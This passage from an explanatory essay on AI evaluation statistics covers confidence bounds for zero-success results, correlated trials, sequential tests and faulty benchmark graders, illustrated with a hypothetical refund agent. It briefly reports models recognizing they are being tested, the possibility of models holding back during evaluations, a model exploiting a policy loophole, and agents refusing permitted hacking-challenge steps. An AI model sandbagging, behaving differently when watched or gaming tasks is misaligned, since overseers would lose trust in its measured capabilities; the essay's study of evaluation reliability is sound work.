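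Developers in this field got warnings, but anyone who planned around the forecasts had less time than expected. The record can't show that other dangerous abilities will also develop in stages.

### What a lower bound can settle

The objection is much weaker when the setup is fixed. If the shop will launch exactly the agent it tested, 33 passes out of 50 is an ordinary estimate of how that agent handles such cases. The estimate may be too high or too low by chance, but it isn't wrong just because the agent would do better with a prompt the shop won't use. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of inference. They hold that a model that answers 60% of the questions from a standard set should do about as well on other questions from the same set, but they are less sure that real tasks resemble the set.

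A lower bound is also useful to others if they know how the testers obtained it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on governing AI hacking tools, recommends that companies publish a model's capability as a lower bound, along with the elicitation conditions. A customer with a better scaffold can then see that the testers didn't try it.

For broader claims, defenders answer that nobody could meet the demand to try every setup. Taken literally, the demand would stop anyone from concluding that GPT-2 can't run a refund desk. Because the objection applies equally to the weakest and the strongest models, it doesn't help a developer decide between them. Other fields accept negative findings on incomplete evidence. Conservation biologists declare a species extinct after thorough surveys of the places where it might live, and they reverse the decision if somebody finds a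 survivor.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares AI tests to drug trials. Early drug approvals treated the lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and disasters such as thalidomide followed. Regulators responded by requiring trials large enough to detect the harms in question, rather than abandoning trials. Kaur argues that AI tests should be treated the same way, because when a harm is common enough, a few hundred clean results can be strong evidence that its rate is low.

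Kaur is much less confident about the claim that no elicitation procedure could produce a harmful output. A clean result on a fixed set of prompts is almost no evidence for that claim, because even a capable model would usually produce one if the behavior is rare. A skilled search that finds nothing is better evidence if it would probably have succeeded had the ability existed. AISI is trying to judge one part of such a search, the computing budget, by finding "minimum informative budgets", beyond which more computing no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. On HealthBench, a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Once a model stops improving, more computing is less likely to help, although a new tool still might.

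Unlike a drug, some models can recognize when they are being tested, which weakens the medical comparison. Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo's evaluation of Claude 4.6, which mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it had the aims its developers intended).

### Where the two views part

"The model can't do it" has three possible meanings, and the objection rules out treating one of them, that no setup would work, as proved. A developer can still hold that claim as a judgment, with more confidence after a better search for a working setup, and give it up if a new setup succeeds.

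The claim that the model fails under the product's own setup still holds. Mahran's distinction between a bare model and a deployed system helps explain why. A new prompt or scaffold is just another input to the bare model, so a later success shows that the earlier testers missed something. But if the prompt and scaffold are parts of the system, changing them creates a different system, and its success doesn't contradict the original system's failure.

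The claim that the model succeeds too rarely also survives this objection, because it concerns average performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes average performance from best-case performance, which testers can explore by closely watching a few attempts and stepping in when an unrelated obstacle blocks the agent. Neither claim survives if the model holds back during the test but not afterwards.

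Apollo itself grants that absence of evidence is "some evidence of absence", so the two sides disagree mostly about how much a failure counts for. That depends on five questions:

- How many failed trials are enough? Defenders think that testers can calculate this for a given setup and success rate. Critics answer that repeating one setup reveals little about the others.
- Was the test sound? Apollo gives the example of SWE-bench, a programming benchmark in which a significant number of the problems turned out to be unsolvable or poorly specified. Nobody thinks that failing an impossible task counts against a model, but people differ on how many such faults remain after a careful check.
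- Was the elicitation good enough? Defenders are willing to stop when reasonable improvements no longer help, while critics doubt that testers can recognize that point.
- What would further training change? Defenders take failure after fine-tuning as stronger evidence of inability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and Barnett and Thiergart add that nobody can train a model on examples that don't exist.
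- How long does the finding last? Even a sound result describes a model with the tools and methods of its time, and the two sides disagree about how soon testers must repeat the work.

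## How many failed trials are enough

For a single setup, testers can calculate how much a run of failures proves, and the calculation is simplest when the model never succeeds. Suppose it succeeds on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances of the next. The probability that all n trials fail is then (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

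(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Statisticians call this value the 95% upper confidence bound. The true success rate could be higher, but a run of failures this long would then have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 trials the bound is close to 3/n, where n is the number of trials. Doctors call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be when no patient in a trial has had it.

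| Trials, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Thirty straight failures don't prove that a model lacks a capability, because a model that succeeds in one of every 11 attempts on average would still produce them nearly 6% of the time. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum optimization, shows how to report such a result by giving the zero with a 9.50% upper limit on the success rate "rather than as evidence of impossibility". It also warns against bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, because resampling 30 zeros produces only more zeros.

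Whether the bound is low enough depends on what the model is for. No shop would want a refund agent that succeeds 9.5% of the time, so 30 failures on 30 varied cases would be enough to reject it. Safety testers often have to rule out much lower success rates. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes audits for AI research agents, calculates that 96 independent attempts would have a 38% chance of missing a method that works 1% of the time. An attacker who could try that method 500 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

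### The refund agent after its repairs

Most product decisions concern a model that succeeds often but perhaps not often enough. Suppose that repairs raise the refund agent's score from 31 to 44 of 50, on fresh tickets that the developers didn't use while making the repairs. That is 88%, and the shop requires 95%. An agent that really handles 95% of such cases could still have been unlucky with these 50. If X is the number of failures, the chance of a result at least this poor is

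P(X ≥ 6) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(50 − k), summed from k = 6 to 50,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which k cases fail. Six failures have a probability of 2.6%, seven 0.9%, eight 0.2%, and all the larger numbers together about 0.1%, which makes 3.8%. By the usual 5% convention, the shop may conclude that the agent's true rate on cases like these is below 95%. The upper confidence bound is 94.6%, so the agent may be falling only slightly short. The 3.8% is also not the probability that the agent meets the requirement. It is the probability of so poor a score if the agent's true rate is exactly 95%.

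With 45 passes, the sum also includes the 6.6% chance of exactly five failures, and the total is 10.4%. The shop can no longer exclude a true rate of 95%, so it can't claim to have shown that the agent falls short. It hasn't shown that the agent reaches that rate either. The upper bound is now about 96%, and the lower bound, calculated the same way, is about 80%. The shop would still have reason not to launch yet, since it set the bar at 48 passes. The two results differ by only one ticket, so one faulty grader could move the total across the 5% line.

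Fifty cases are too few to reliably detect a small shortfall from the required 95%. An agent with a true rate of 80% would score 44 or lower about 95% of the time, but an agent with a true rate of 90% would do so only 38% of the time, so the shop would usually miss the second agent's shortfall. With 180 cases, it would detect that shortfall about 80% of the time. Fifty cases are also too few to prove success at the same standard. Even a perfect score puts the lower bound on the true rate at 94.2%, and the shop would need 59 straight passes to show that the true rate is above 95%.

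### Trials that share a task or a cause

These figures assume 50 independent cases. If the shop instead ran each of five tickets ten times, it would still have 50 results but much less information. If the agent failed one ticket all ten times, the nine repeat failures would help show that it can't solve that ticket, but they would provide almost no evidence about whether it can help other customers.

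A correlation, usually written ρ, measures how much repeated results resemble one another. At zero, each repeat counts as a new trial, and at one, repeats add nothing. When N trials come in groups of m, the effective sample size, or the number of independent trials that would carry about the same information, is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this correlation on GAIA, a set of questions that agents answer by reasoning and using tools. Each question was run 64 times, and the correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty. If the refund tickets behaved similarly, running all 50 of them ten times would give 500 results, but only as much information as 63 to 134 independent ones. The paper therefore recommends using more tasks and fewer repeats when the number of trials is fixed. It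 calculates that, with typical variation between tasks, running 100 tasks four times each gives a 68% smaller standard error than running ten tasks 40 times each.

Repeating trials is more useful when only the tasks in the test matter. *New Report*, which the US standards agency NIST released in February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the test includes only some of those questions. A shop faces this larger uncertainty because its customers will bring new cases.

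Different tasks can also fail together. If several tickets involve gift cards and the agent misunderstands the gift-card rule, one misunderstanding produces several failures. Suppose that the 50 tickets fall into ten groups of five, with a correlation of only 0.1 within each group. Their effective number is then about 36. An agent with a true rate of 95% would score 44 or lower about 6.7% of the time instead of 3.8%, and the shop would lose its finding. (Faults in the test environment can have the same effect, as Anthropic found when strict resource limits cut trials short.)

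The correction can be much larger on public benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, asks many questions about each passage. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) accounted for the shared passages and found a standard error three times as large as the usual formula gave, as if the test had about a ninth as many questions.

A model grader also tends to repeat its verdict when it grades the same item again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts on one item from the same model provided only as much information as between one and two independent verdicts. Using different models may add little, because they can make similar mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges for this reason.

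Reports also need to state what they are counting. Kaur gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that produce such an answer is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual answers, and readers can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful because the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640.

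### Tests for the absence of a capability

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) applies the same statistics to safety claims, using a one-sided test. The tester chooses a threshold, the success rate at which the capability would matter, and provisionally assumes that the model reaches it. The tester may conclude that the true rate is below the threshold only if the observed number of successes would be improbably low under that assumption. The refund shop used this test with a 95% success rate as its threshold.

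If the threshold is a 5% success rate, a tester needs 59 trials to rule it out when the model fails every one, and 93 when the model succeeds once. Twenty trials can't support a negative conclusion whatever the results, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 20 more than a third of the time. Statisticians call such a test underpowered. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to show it.

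Testing many capabilities makes the problem worse. If a developer tests ten, each exactly at its threshold, and accepts a 5% risk of error on each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 40%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, leaving 0.5% for each. The Simes correction, which is less strict, ranks the results and compares them with rising limits that start at the Bonferroni level.

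Colombi, Beraha and colleagues extend the rule of three to several categories in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). For M categories, n trials and an error rate α, the upper bound on the highest success rate is log(M/α)/n. With α = 0.05, 300 failures on each of ten capabilities give a bound of 1.8%, compared with 1.0% for one capability. Colombi and colleagues warn against counting only the categories with no successes, since the results determine which those are.

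A sequential test can save many of these trials by checking the evidence after each one. The shop could test whether the agent passes 95% of cases or only 85%. It keeps a running ratio, starting at 1, of how likely the results so far would be at an 85% pass rate to how likely they would be at 95%. A failure is three times as likely at the lower rate (15% against 5%), so it multiplies the ratio by three. A pass multiplies it by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. If the shop accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction, it rejects the agent when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. Three failures at the start would lead the shop to reject the agent, since 3 × 3 × 3 is 27. Without any failures, it would accept the agent after 27 passes.

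Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that a sequential test of this kind needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. *AgentAssay* (2026), which uses the method to check whether an agent has got worse, reports a larger saving in one example. To tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, a fixed test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test stops after about 52 on average if the agent still passes 90%. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening evaluations, notes that the saving depends on how hard the question is. For example, an agent that passes about 91% of cases would keep the shop's ratio between the two limits for many trials.

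The plan has to include the stopping rule. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) points out that the usual zero-event bound holds only when testers fix the number of trials beforehand, and that stopping in response to the results requires a sequential method. A team that keeps adding tickets until its score crosses the 5% line is more likely to get the result it wants by chance.

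### What a clean result is worth

A bound doesn't show how much a result should change anyone's mind. Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Kaur's examples concern harmful answers to red-team prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to successes on a task. Kaur asks whether a model gives harmful answers at some worrying rate or at half that rate, and supposes that 520 prompts, the number in the benchmark AdvBench, produce no harmful answers.

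If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)^520 ≈ 0.77.

Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the worrying rate a probability of 44%. The testing would barely have changed their opinion, because even a model with the worrying rate would produce a clean result 59% of the time. If the worrying rate is instead 1 in 100, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

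At the higher of these rates, even one harmful answer in 520 would be reassuring. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers on average, and a model with half that rate would give two or three. Exactly one harmful answer is about seven times as likely from the safer model. This is consistent with the critics' point that one success can refute a claim of complete inability, because Kaur's calculation concerns how often a model gives harmful answers.

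Kaur also shows how the number of trials needed depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a developer thinks the two rates are equally likely and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The developer should then require odds of at least 100 to 1 in favor of the lower rate before release. That takes 915 clean trials when the worrying rate is 1 in 100, and 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000. Anyone who considers the two mistakes about equally bad can act on much less evidence.

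When the required number of trials is too large, using a better test helps more than running more trials. Suppose a skilled red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of models that have a dangerous capability and appears to succeed against 10% of those that don't. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. By Kaur's calculation, reaching the same ratio with weak prompts, whose success rates against the two kinds of model are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, takes about 4,400 failures. A second failed campaign lowers the ratio to about 0.012.

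A high success rate alone isn't enough. If the campaign appeared to succeed against 85% of the harmless models as well, one failure would give a ratio of only 0.67, and five would count for slightly less than one failure of the sharper campaign. At 90% for both groups, a failure would be no evidence at all. The shop can apply this by choosing cases that good agents nearly always pass and weak ones usually fail. If the figures are 95% and 30%, each failure is 14 times as likely from a weak agent, whereas on routine refunds that both kinds handle well it would hardly distinguish them. (Scores on such selected cases say little about the pass rate on everyday ones, so the shop would still need a representative sample to check its 95%.)

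Kaur recommends measuring the first of the campaign's two success rates on a positive control, a model known to have the capability, and notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the rate. The second is harder to estimate, because testers need models they know to lack the capability. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to interpreting safety data, similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects as well as how many patients took part. The campaign could also seem better at detecting the capability than it is if the tested model recognizes the test and holds back but the control model doesn't.

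If an expert tries 100 prompts, choosing each one based on the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, not 100. To run a second trial, the testers must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

### Zeros that developers have reported

In an audit from October 2026, Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for safety claims from eight AI developers. For three of them, Singh found a zero with a count, although each counted something different:

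- OpenAI reported that o3-mini failed all ten attempts at a single task involving AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound is 26%, and it applies only to that task.
- Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of four reverse-engineering challenges, scored by whether any of 30 attempts succeeded. Treating the four as a random sample of similar challenges gives an upper bound of 53% on the share that the model could solve under the same rule. Counting 120 separate attempts would give 2.5%, but that figure would concern single attempts and would treat repeats of the same four challenges as independent.
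- Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved none of 13 hacking challenges, with between five and 30 attempts at each. The corresponding bound is 21%.

These bounds are wide because the samples are small, so the zero successes alone can't rule out a success rate of one in ten. The developers may have had stronger evidence for their conclusions, since a system card usually draws on many tests.

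The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft gave no denominator, and Singh found no qualifying document from Mistral. Microsoft's claim was a 0% rate of self-harm defects for its model Phi-4-Mini. Without the number of trials or the rounding rule, a reader can't calculate a bound on the true rate, or even be sure that the number of defects was zero. The audit doesn't show how common such reporting is, because Singh deliberately looked for zero or near-zero results and took only one claim from each developer. Singh also notes that a number missing from that claim may appear elsewhere. But Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures found the same weakness. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact number of trials, and none included the information needed to correct for related trials.

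## Failures caused by the test itself

This arithmetic assumes that the failures are the model's own. If a grader rejects every correct answer to a task, 100 failed trials put the upper bound on the success rate at 3%, and more trials lower it further, even if the model solves the task every time. Developers therefore need to check the test before they count the failures. Public benchmarks have had enough faults to suggest that such a check will often find some.

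### Hidden requirements and strict graders

Some task descriptions leave out a condition that the grader enforces. Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical jobs such as building software from source code. If a task asks for a script without naming a file path, but the tests check only one path, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

The instructions in several of METR's tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. According to Anthropic, Claude and similar models lost points for following the instructions, and models that disregarded the target did better. A shop that used those results to choose a refund agent might have picked a model that was worse at following the shop's policy.

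METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a later revision of its suite, which then had 170 tasks. METR removed 15 tasks and changed the definitions of 40, generally because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or a model could easily pass them by cheating.

Instructions from different parts of the setup can also conflict. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in AssistantBench, which tests agents on web research. The benchmark's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful in a separate field. Some models then gave their reason for not answering as the answer, which lowered their accuracy.

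Other graders are correct when written but later go out of date. OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, relied partly on old versions of websites. One of its graders looked for a page element that the site had since removed, so it marked correct actions as wrong. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, estimates that such problems lowered agents' OSWorld scores by 28 percentage points.

Faults can also raise scores. Seven of the ten agent benchmarks in the same audit contained shortcuts or impossible tasks. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, because many of them required leaving the database unchanged. A developer who fixes only the faults that lower the agent's score will get a score that is too high.

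Whether a grader is at fault can depend on whom the agent works for. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic thinks the model's solution was better for the customer than the intended one, but an airline might prefer the original failing grade.

### CORE-Bench, from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a scientific paper. In its hardest version, the agent must install the necessary software, run the analysis and answer questions about the results. When the benchmark's maintainers tested Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, their standard scaffold, it scored 42%. The older Opus 4.1 had scored 51% with the same scaffold, a hint that something was wrong.

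Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and it scored 78%. Carlini also found errors in the grading. The maintainers spent three days checking the results and published their account as *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

The most common kind of grading error occurred when a paper's code gave exactly the same number every time it ran. Scientific code can give slightly different numbers on each run, and the maintainers had sensibly allowed for this by running each paper's code three times and accepting any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. By the usual formula, that range extends about five standard deviations on either side of the average of the three runs. When all three runs give the same number, the standard deviation is zero, so the range shrinks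 to a single point and the grader rejects any difference in rounding. Anthropic mentions a case where the expected answer was 96.124991… and the grader penalized "96.12".

Other tasks were so vague that the grader marked valid interpretations as wrong. The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked eight of these tasks as correct. They removed a ninth task because the paper's dataset was no longer online, so nobody could have reproduced the result. The score rose to 95%, and the agent now failed only two tasks, because of unresolved software dependencies and because it did not identify the relevant results.

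The scaffold therefore accounted for 36 of the 53 points gained, and the grading repairs for 17. Only the grading problems were clearly a fault in the test. The scaffold's effect also varied between models. Claude Code raised Sonnet 4.5 from 44% to 62%, but Opus 4.1 did almost ten points worse with it than with CORE-Agent. The maintainers weren't sure why, but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models for Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. On another set of tasks, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's default scaffolds.

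The 95% also isn't directly comparable with other models' scores, because the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually validated score for this entry and automatic scores for the rest. Some of those other agents may have lost points because of the same grading problems.

These maintainers had reproduced every paper's results themselves to keep out impossible tasks, but a known correct answer shows only that a grader accepts that answer, not that it accepts every correct one. When the maintainers built the benchmark, the best agents scored only about 20%, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The maintainers concluded that automatic grading had worked for roughly the first 80% of the benchmark and that people had to check the rest.

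### Running out of memory

An agent that runs programs can fail because its computer is too weak. To measure how often this happens, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings and kept everything else the same. The strictest setting shut down an agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded the memory or processing power recommended for the task. The model scored six points higher with no limit than under the strictest setting.

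Tripling the recommended resources cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1% but barely changed the score, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on the way to a correct solution. Increasing resources further cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised the score by almost four points, because agents could now use methods that would not run on a smaller machine. On one statistics task, for example, some models began by installing a large collection of data-science software, which used up the memory before they had written any code for the solution. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory.

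A recorded crash doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have succeeded. Some resource limits are also a legitimate part of the test. If the finished product will run on a small machine, an agent that needs a large one has failed the relevant test. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed resource allowance and a higher cutoff, set close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would produce.

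The size of the effect depends on the task. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because its servers responded more slowly when busy, but it hasn't measured this.

### When every trial fails

When no agent ever passes a task, the first possibility to check is that the task is broken. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that, with the strongest models, zero successes in 100 trials of a task is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent".

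The rule that zero successes usually mean a broken task becomes less reliable as more of the suite is beyond the model. Suppose that in a suite of 100 tasks, eight are broken and two are beyond the model. All ten will show zero successes, so a task with zero successes has an 80% chance of being broken. If 40 tasks are beyond the model instead of two, that chance falls to 17%. The rule suits everyday work such as handling refunds, most of which a strong model can do. It is a poor guide for small models, or for safety tests whose designers chose tasks because they expected models to fail.

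METR's results show that zero scores caused by a model's inability, rather than by a broken task, can be common on hard tasks. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every run on about a third of them, passed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times, and six failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, so these results don't directly test a rule about 100 trials. But METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and repairs the faults it finds, so it would be surprising if a third of these tasks were broken.

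Progress since then is also evidence that a score of zero doesn't always mean the task is faulty. On METR's revised suite, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person less than four minutes, and Opus 4.5 did as well on tasks that take more than five hours. Many of the tasks GPT-4 failed must therefore have been sound.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known argument about whether a test or a model was at fault began in June 2025, when researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small versions, but performance fell sharply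 beyond about eight disks. The models also wrote less reasoning on the puzzles they failed to solve. The researchers took these results as evidence of a basic limit on how the models reason.

Critics found that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, pairs made up of a person and their protector must cross a river in a small boat, and no one may be with another pair's protector unless their own is present. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, states that the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people or the number of pairs is at most 2k − 1, where k is the boat's capacity. A boat for three can therefore take at most five pairs across. Apple had tested models on larger groups with a three-person boat and counted their failures against them.

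The Apple researchers replied that most models had already failed with three pairs, a puzzle solvable in 11 moves. This is a good defense of the results on small crossings, but the impossible crossings are still worthless as evidence. When the replication used only solvable crossings, models managed some with more than 100 pairs. This is compatible with the failures at three pairs because crossings that large need a boat that holds at least four, which lets two pairs cross together and one pair bring the boat back, repeatedly. A small crossing in a tight boat takes more planning.

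The other main objection, in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was that the models ran out of room to answer. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. *Comment* estimates ten tokens (the word fragments that models write) for each move, after correcting an earlier version that had stated five. If a model must repeat the full list of moves at every step, eight disks require about

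5 × 255² ≈ 325,000 tokens.

If the model writes the list only once, eight disks take 2,550 tokens and ten disks take about 10,000. The objection is therefore strong if Apple's instructions mean that the model should write the list more than once, but weak if they mean that it should write the list once.

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested whether models fail because they run out of tokens. It used only the Tower of Hanoi, since every version of that puzzle has a solution. The models had 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut short. They used fewer tokens than they would have if the limit were the cause, and the study concluded that the token limit was not the main constraint. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* also let models work through the puzzle in stages, and they still had trouble at around eight disks.

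The models did fail at long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but the reason is less clear. Accuracy can fall sharply without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, will complete a three-disk puzzle 93% of the time and an eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. But the Apple researchers have evidence that length doesn't explain everything, because the models failed earlier on Checker Jumping, which needs fewer moves. Giving the models the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help either. When critics suggested that the models had already memorized the method, the researchers reported similar results on the less familiar Checker Jumping.

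A developer can accept the narrow finding that these 2025 models could not reliably write out long solutions by hand. That finding is not enough to support the broader claim about reasoning, and the impossible crossings provide no evidence for it.

### Reading the transcripts

A pass or fail alone isn't enough to tell which kind of fault caused it, so somebody has to look at what the agent did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) did this for τ-bench's 50 airline tasks in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* and found faults in 25. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

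Removing these 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models (the chance of succeeding on all five attempts) from 20.8% of 50 tasks to 40.0% of 25, which is about ten tasks in both cases. The score nearly doubled because the agents had almost never been consistent on the faulty tasks, which no longer counted. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test had understated the agents' ability by about half, but nobody knows how the agents would have done on repaired versions of those tasks. The remaining tasks were also hard for them, and the average agent was consistent on only two-fifths.

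Under their procedure for sorting failures, a reviewer looks for faults in the test only after ruling out mistakes by the agent. For each failed run, the reviewer first checks whether the agent broke a written policy, and then whether it ignored something the customer clearly wanted. If it did neither, the reviewer checks whether the answer key conflicts with the policy or the database, or whether the instructions have more than one reasonable meaning. Because the procedure covers only failed runs, it can't find passes that the agent didn't deserve.

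AI judges can do some of this reading, but they flag too many tasks as faulty. The human reviewers identified 25 of the 50 tasks as faulty. GPT-5 flagged 23 of those but wrongly flagged 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 but wrongly flagged nine others. Human reviewers also disagree with each other. A separate manual review at Amazon reached the same verdict as Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, where chance would have produced agreement on about 25.

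Even when a transcript shows a problem, that problem may not have caused the failure. Kapoor and colleagues used AI judges to study 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent had met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. But on two of the benchmarks, nearly every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. And on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents had violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed tasks. Kirgis and colleagues advise comparing how often a problem appears in successful and failed runs, and not calling it a cause without an experiment. For a developer, that experiment usually means removing the obstacle and running the task again.

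Transcripts can also show that the model didn't try. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes unexpectedly low scores on a set of hacking challenges. In some transcripts, the agent declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found only a few of these refusals. A refusal is a real failure if the model will also refuse in the product, but it is poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. When there are too many transcripts to read, Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling runs that came close to a limit, tasks whose results varied between attempts, and easy tasks failed by an agent that solved harder ones.

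Some developers would rather put this effort into better tests or spend the money on more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that nobody can foresee everything a capable agent will do, and CORE-Bench supports this claim. They also argue that reading a few transcripts closely is worth more than additional runs, an argument that is most convincing for a small suite.

### Checking the refund agent's 19 failures

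The refund shop has only 19 failures, so it can check every one. For each failed task, a member of the support staff first creates a reference solution by settling the case by hand in the test system, and the developers run the graders on the result. Three correct refunds fail because the grader requires them to include postage, which the shop's policy forbids. In a fourth task, nobody can settle the case because the order is missing from the test database.

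Two experienced support workers then judge each task separately. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passes. The support workers disagree about two tickets because the refund depends on whether the customer opened the package, and neither ticket includes that information.

Finally, the developers read the transcripts. In one, the order lookup timed out and the agent never saw the order. In the other 12, they find nothing wrong with the task, the grader or the test environment.

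| What the shop found | Failures | After repair and rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Grader wrongly expects postage | 3 | 3 pass |
| Order missing from the database | 1 | 1 passes |
| Ticket omits whether the package was opened | 2 | 1 passes, 1 fails |
| Order lookup timed out | 1 | 1 fails |
| No fault in the test | 12 | 12 fail |

Seven failures involved a faulty test, and five of these become passes after the repair. In the other two, the agent then fails because of its own mistake, which it had no chance to make before the repair. If the shop had deleted the seven tasks instead, it would have missed both of these mistakes.

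The repairs have to make the tasks fair without making them easier. For example, the developers can add the missing fact about the package, but adding a reminder of the rule that applies would hide a failure. They write down each fault before they rerun the task, so they can't decide afterwards that any task the agent fails must be faulty.

They also check the 31 passes. In one, the customer wasn't entitled to a refund, and the agent ended the conversation without answering. The run passed because the database was correctly left unchanged. It fails once the grader also requires a reply to the customer.

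If the other results stay the same, the agent now passes 35 of 50, or 70%. (Some would change by chance, which is a reason to run each task several times.) The agent is still 13 passes short of the required 48, and the shop can no longer blame the test for any of the remaining 15 failures.

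## Failures of prompting, tools and computing budget

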